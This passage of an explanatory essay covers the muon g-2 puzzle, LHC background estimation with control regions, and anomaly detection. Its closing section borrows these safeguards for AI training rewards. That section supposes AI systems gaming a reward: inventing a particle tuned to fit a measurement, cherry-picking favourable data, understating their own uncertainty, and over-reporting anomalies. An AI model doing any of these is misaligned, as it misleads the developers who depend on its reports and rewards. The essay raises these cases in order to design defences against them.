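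The word "fluke" is harder to defend, because nobody has fully explained what went wrong with the older method. *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the new calculations clash with other experiments. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) computed a smaller strong-force term. Their result differs by 4.6 standard deviations from the value inferred from collision data when those data exclude the newest experiment, CMD-3 in Novosibirsk.

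The collision experiments also disagree with one another. For one important range of energies, Zhang gives the two-pion contribution as 3,606 ± 21 from the Italian experiment KLOE and 3,793 ± 30 from CMD-3. The difference of 187 is about three-quarters of the gap that had suggested new physics. A panel of experts questioned the CMD-3 team at length and found no mistake. Aliberti and colleagues found no scientific grounds for discarding any of the experiments, so they left all the collision data out of the main term.

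Simulators may be part of the trouble. Several of these experiments use a program called Phokhara to simulate the photons the colliding particles emit. The BABAR experiment in California found that about 3.5% of its events contained three energetic photons, which Phokhara can't produce, and that the program generated about 25% too many energetic photons at small angles. According to Zhang, BABAR's 2009 result is unaffected, but measurements that rely heavily on Phokhara may be affected.

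CMD-3 exposed another weakness in a standard simulation, which treats pions as points. Its prediction for how unevenly positive and negative pions fly forward and backward was off by about 1%. Calculations that allowed for the pion's internal structure removed the mismatch. The error cancels in CMD-3's main result, but Hertzog and Hoferichter think related errors could matter for experiments that use a different technique.

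So the muon's apparent conflict with the Standard Model most likely came from a problem in the prediction. The model's laws were the same in 2020 and 2025. Physicists found the problem because they could obtain the same term in the prediction in two largely independent ways.

### Searching for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider

A second kind of test looks for new particles directly. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva smashes protons together, and detectors record what comes out. Most collisions involve only familiar processes, which physicists call background. A new particle would add a few collisions of a different kind, called the signal.

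A typical search for a new particle starts with simulation. One program generates random collisions at the rates the Standard Model implies, along with others that contain the hypothetical particle. A second program follows every outgoing particle through a model of the detector and computes the electronic readings it would produce. The simulated collisions look like real ones, except that the physicists know which contain the new particle.

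Next, they train a classifier, usually a neural network, on these labeled examples. It scores each collision by how much it resembles the signal, and collisions above a chosen score form the signal region. The physicists normally choose this score before they look at the real data in that region. If they have simulated the new particle badly, the classifier will sort collisions poorly and may miss a real signal, but this won't produce a false discovery as long as their estimate of the remaining background is right.

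#### How an error in the background makes or hides a particle

Suppose the simulation predicts 400 background collisions in the signal region and the detector records 480. A count expected to be 400 typically varies by √400, or 20, so the excess of 80 is four standard deviations. But if the simulator underestimated the background by a sixth, the true background is 480, and no new particle is needed to explain the count.

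The opposite error, overestimating the background, can hide a new particle. If the true background is 400 events, the particle adds 80, and the simulator predicts a background of 480, the recorded count will match the simulation.

Physicists guard against both errors with a control region, a set of real collisions that are similar to the background but should contain almost no signal. They compute

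background in signal region = real collisions in control region × (simulated background in signal region / simulated background in control region)

In the first example, suppose the simulator gives 4,000 collisions in the control region and the detector records 4,800. The corrected background is 4,800 × 400 / 4,000 = 480, so the false signal disappears. In the second, the simulator gives 4,800 and the detector records 4,000. The corrected background is 4,000 × 480 / 4,800 = 400, and the hidden excess of 80 appears. The simulator now supplies only the ratio between the two regions, so an error common to both cancels.

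The control region has to be free of the new particle, or the correction will treat part of the signal as background. The ratio can also be wrong. A classifier trained on simulated collisions favors the kinds of collision for which the simulator produces almost no background, and the simulator may have left out background of those kinds. This is another case of the winner's curse. A control region reveals the omission only if the missing background also occurs there. Physicists therefore often test the ratio on a third set of real collisions, between the two regions, before they look at the signal region.

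#### Carrying the uncertainty into the result

A systematic uncertainty is an error that stays the same however many collisions the detector records. To estimate it, physicists vary the simulator's uncertain settings, such as the calibration of the detector's energy readings, and see how much the predicted background changes. They then include these changes in the final statistical fit.

Suppose the ratio in the first example is uncertain by 10%, or 48 collisions. Together with the chance variation in a count of 480, the total uncertainty is

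√(480 + 48²) ≈ 53

A real signal of 80 on top of that background would then have a significance of only 1.5 standard deviations instead of 3.7. Recording ten times as many collisions would hardly help, because the signal would grow to 800 but the systematic uncertainty would grow to 480, keeping the result below 1.7 standard deviations. Only a better simulator or a better control region would settle the question.

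### Looking for anomalies without a theory

This kind of search can miss a particle that nobody thought to simulate. Physicists use anomaly detection to look for unusual collisions without assuming a particular new theory.

One method assumes only that the new particle has a definite mass, so that the collisions producing it cluster around one value of the total mass computed from the debris. The physicist picks a narrow band of masses and trains a classifier to tell real collisions inside the band from those just outside it. If both groups contain only background, there should be almost no difference for the classifier to learn. If the band also contains a new particle, the classifier can learn to recognize the collisions that produced it without any simulated examples.

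For instance, 100 signal collisions among 10,000 background ones make an excess of one standard deviation, too small to notice. If the classifier keeps 40% of the signal and 1% of the background, 40 signal collisions remain among 100 background ones, an excess of four standard deviations. The physicist has to apply the classifier to collisions it wasn't trained on, because it could pick out chance patterns in the ones it was.

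*The LHC Olympics 2020* (2021) describes a blind test of such methods. Teams practiced on one set of simulated collisions and then received "black boxes" that might or might not contain an anomaly. The first box held a million collisions, 834 of which involved a new particle about 4,000 times as heavy as a proton, and the best entries gave close estimates of its mass. The second box held no new particle, so a method that always reports a discovery would fail on it. The third held a new particle that decayed in two different ways, and no team found it.

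These results show that anomaly detection can work, but also that a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is no new particle. The challenge used only simulated collisions, so it did not test how the methods perform when a real detector has faults, which can look as unusual as a new particle. A search through many mass bands also finds flukes. Among 1,000 independent bands with no signal, more than one should show an excess of three standard deviations by chance. Physicists therefore need to confirm an anomaly in new data and work out what caused it.

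Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, who works on one of the LHC's detectors, told the panel that the collider produces far more data than people or current algorithms can handle. Much of it is therefore thrown away, and no method can search it afterwards. She sometimes lies awake thinking that major discoveries are being lost with it.

### What a training reward could copy

These physicists were not designing rewards for AI, so we can only infer how their safeguards would work in training. The muon case suggests that rewarding agreement with a measurement is not enough. One AI system could explain the 2023 result by keeping the 2020 calculation and adding an undiscovered particle whose properties are chosen so that it contributes exactly 245. Another could argue that the calculation's strong-force term is too low and arrive at the 2025 prediction, which is 22 below the measured value. A reward for closeness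 would favor the invented particle, just as it would have favored a suitably heavy Vulcan. It would be safer to reward a claim of new physics only after a second, independent method had reproduced the accepted theory's prediction.

The developer would also have to choose the inputs in advance. An AI free to choose between KLOE's data and CMD-3's could move the prediction by 187, enough to create or remove most of the discrepancy, without making a false statement or an arithmetic error.

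The reward could take systematic uncertainty into account. If a simulator's scores are uncertain by 10%, two designs whose scores differ by 3% should usually receive the same reward, because training would otherwise favor whichever one the simulator overrates. The AI shouldn't estimate that uncertainty itself, since it could increase its reward by underestimating it.

The counterpart of a control region would be a set of real trials close to what the policy currently does. If a gait succeeds in 90% of simulated trials and 60% of real ones, a developer could multiply the simulated success rates of similar gaits by two-thirds. The developer would have to remeasure this ratio as training changes the gait.

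Blinding is the hardest safeguard to copy. A physicist looks at the answer once, after completing the analysis, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to its score after every round. A developer would therefore need to hold back some measurements and use them only after training ends.

Training could include empty boxes as well. Suppose an AI earns 1 for reporting a real anomaly, loses c for a false alarm and gets 0 for reporting nothing. If it thinks an anomaly is real with probability p, reporting it pays on average when

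p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for false reports, reporting every anomaly maximizes the expected reward, but with c = 19, a report raises the expected reward only if its probability of being correct is above 95%. The developer can apply this rule to simulated data, where the right answer is known, but on real data someone first has to find out whether the anomaly was a new particle, a faulty detector or an error in the simulated background.
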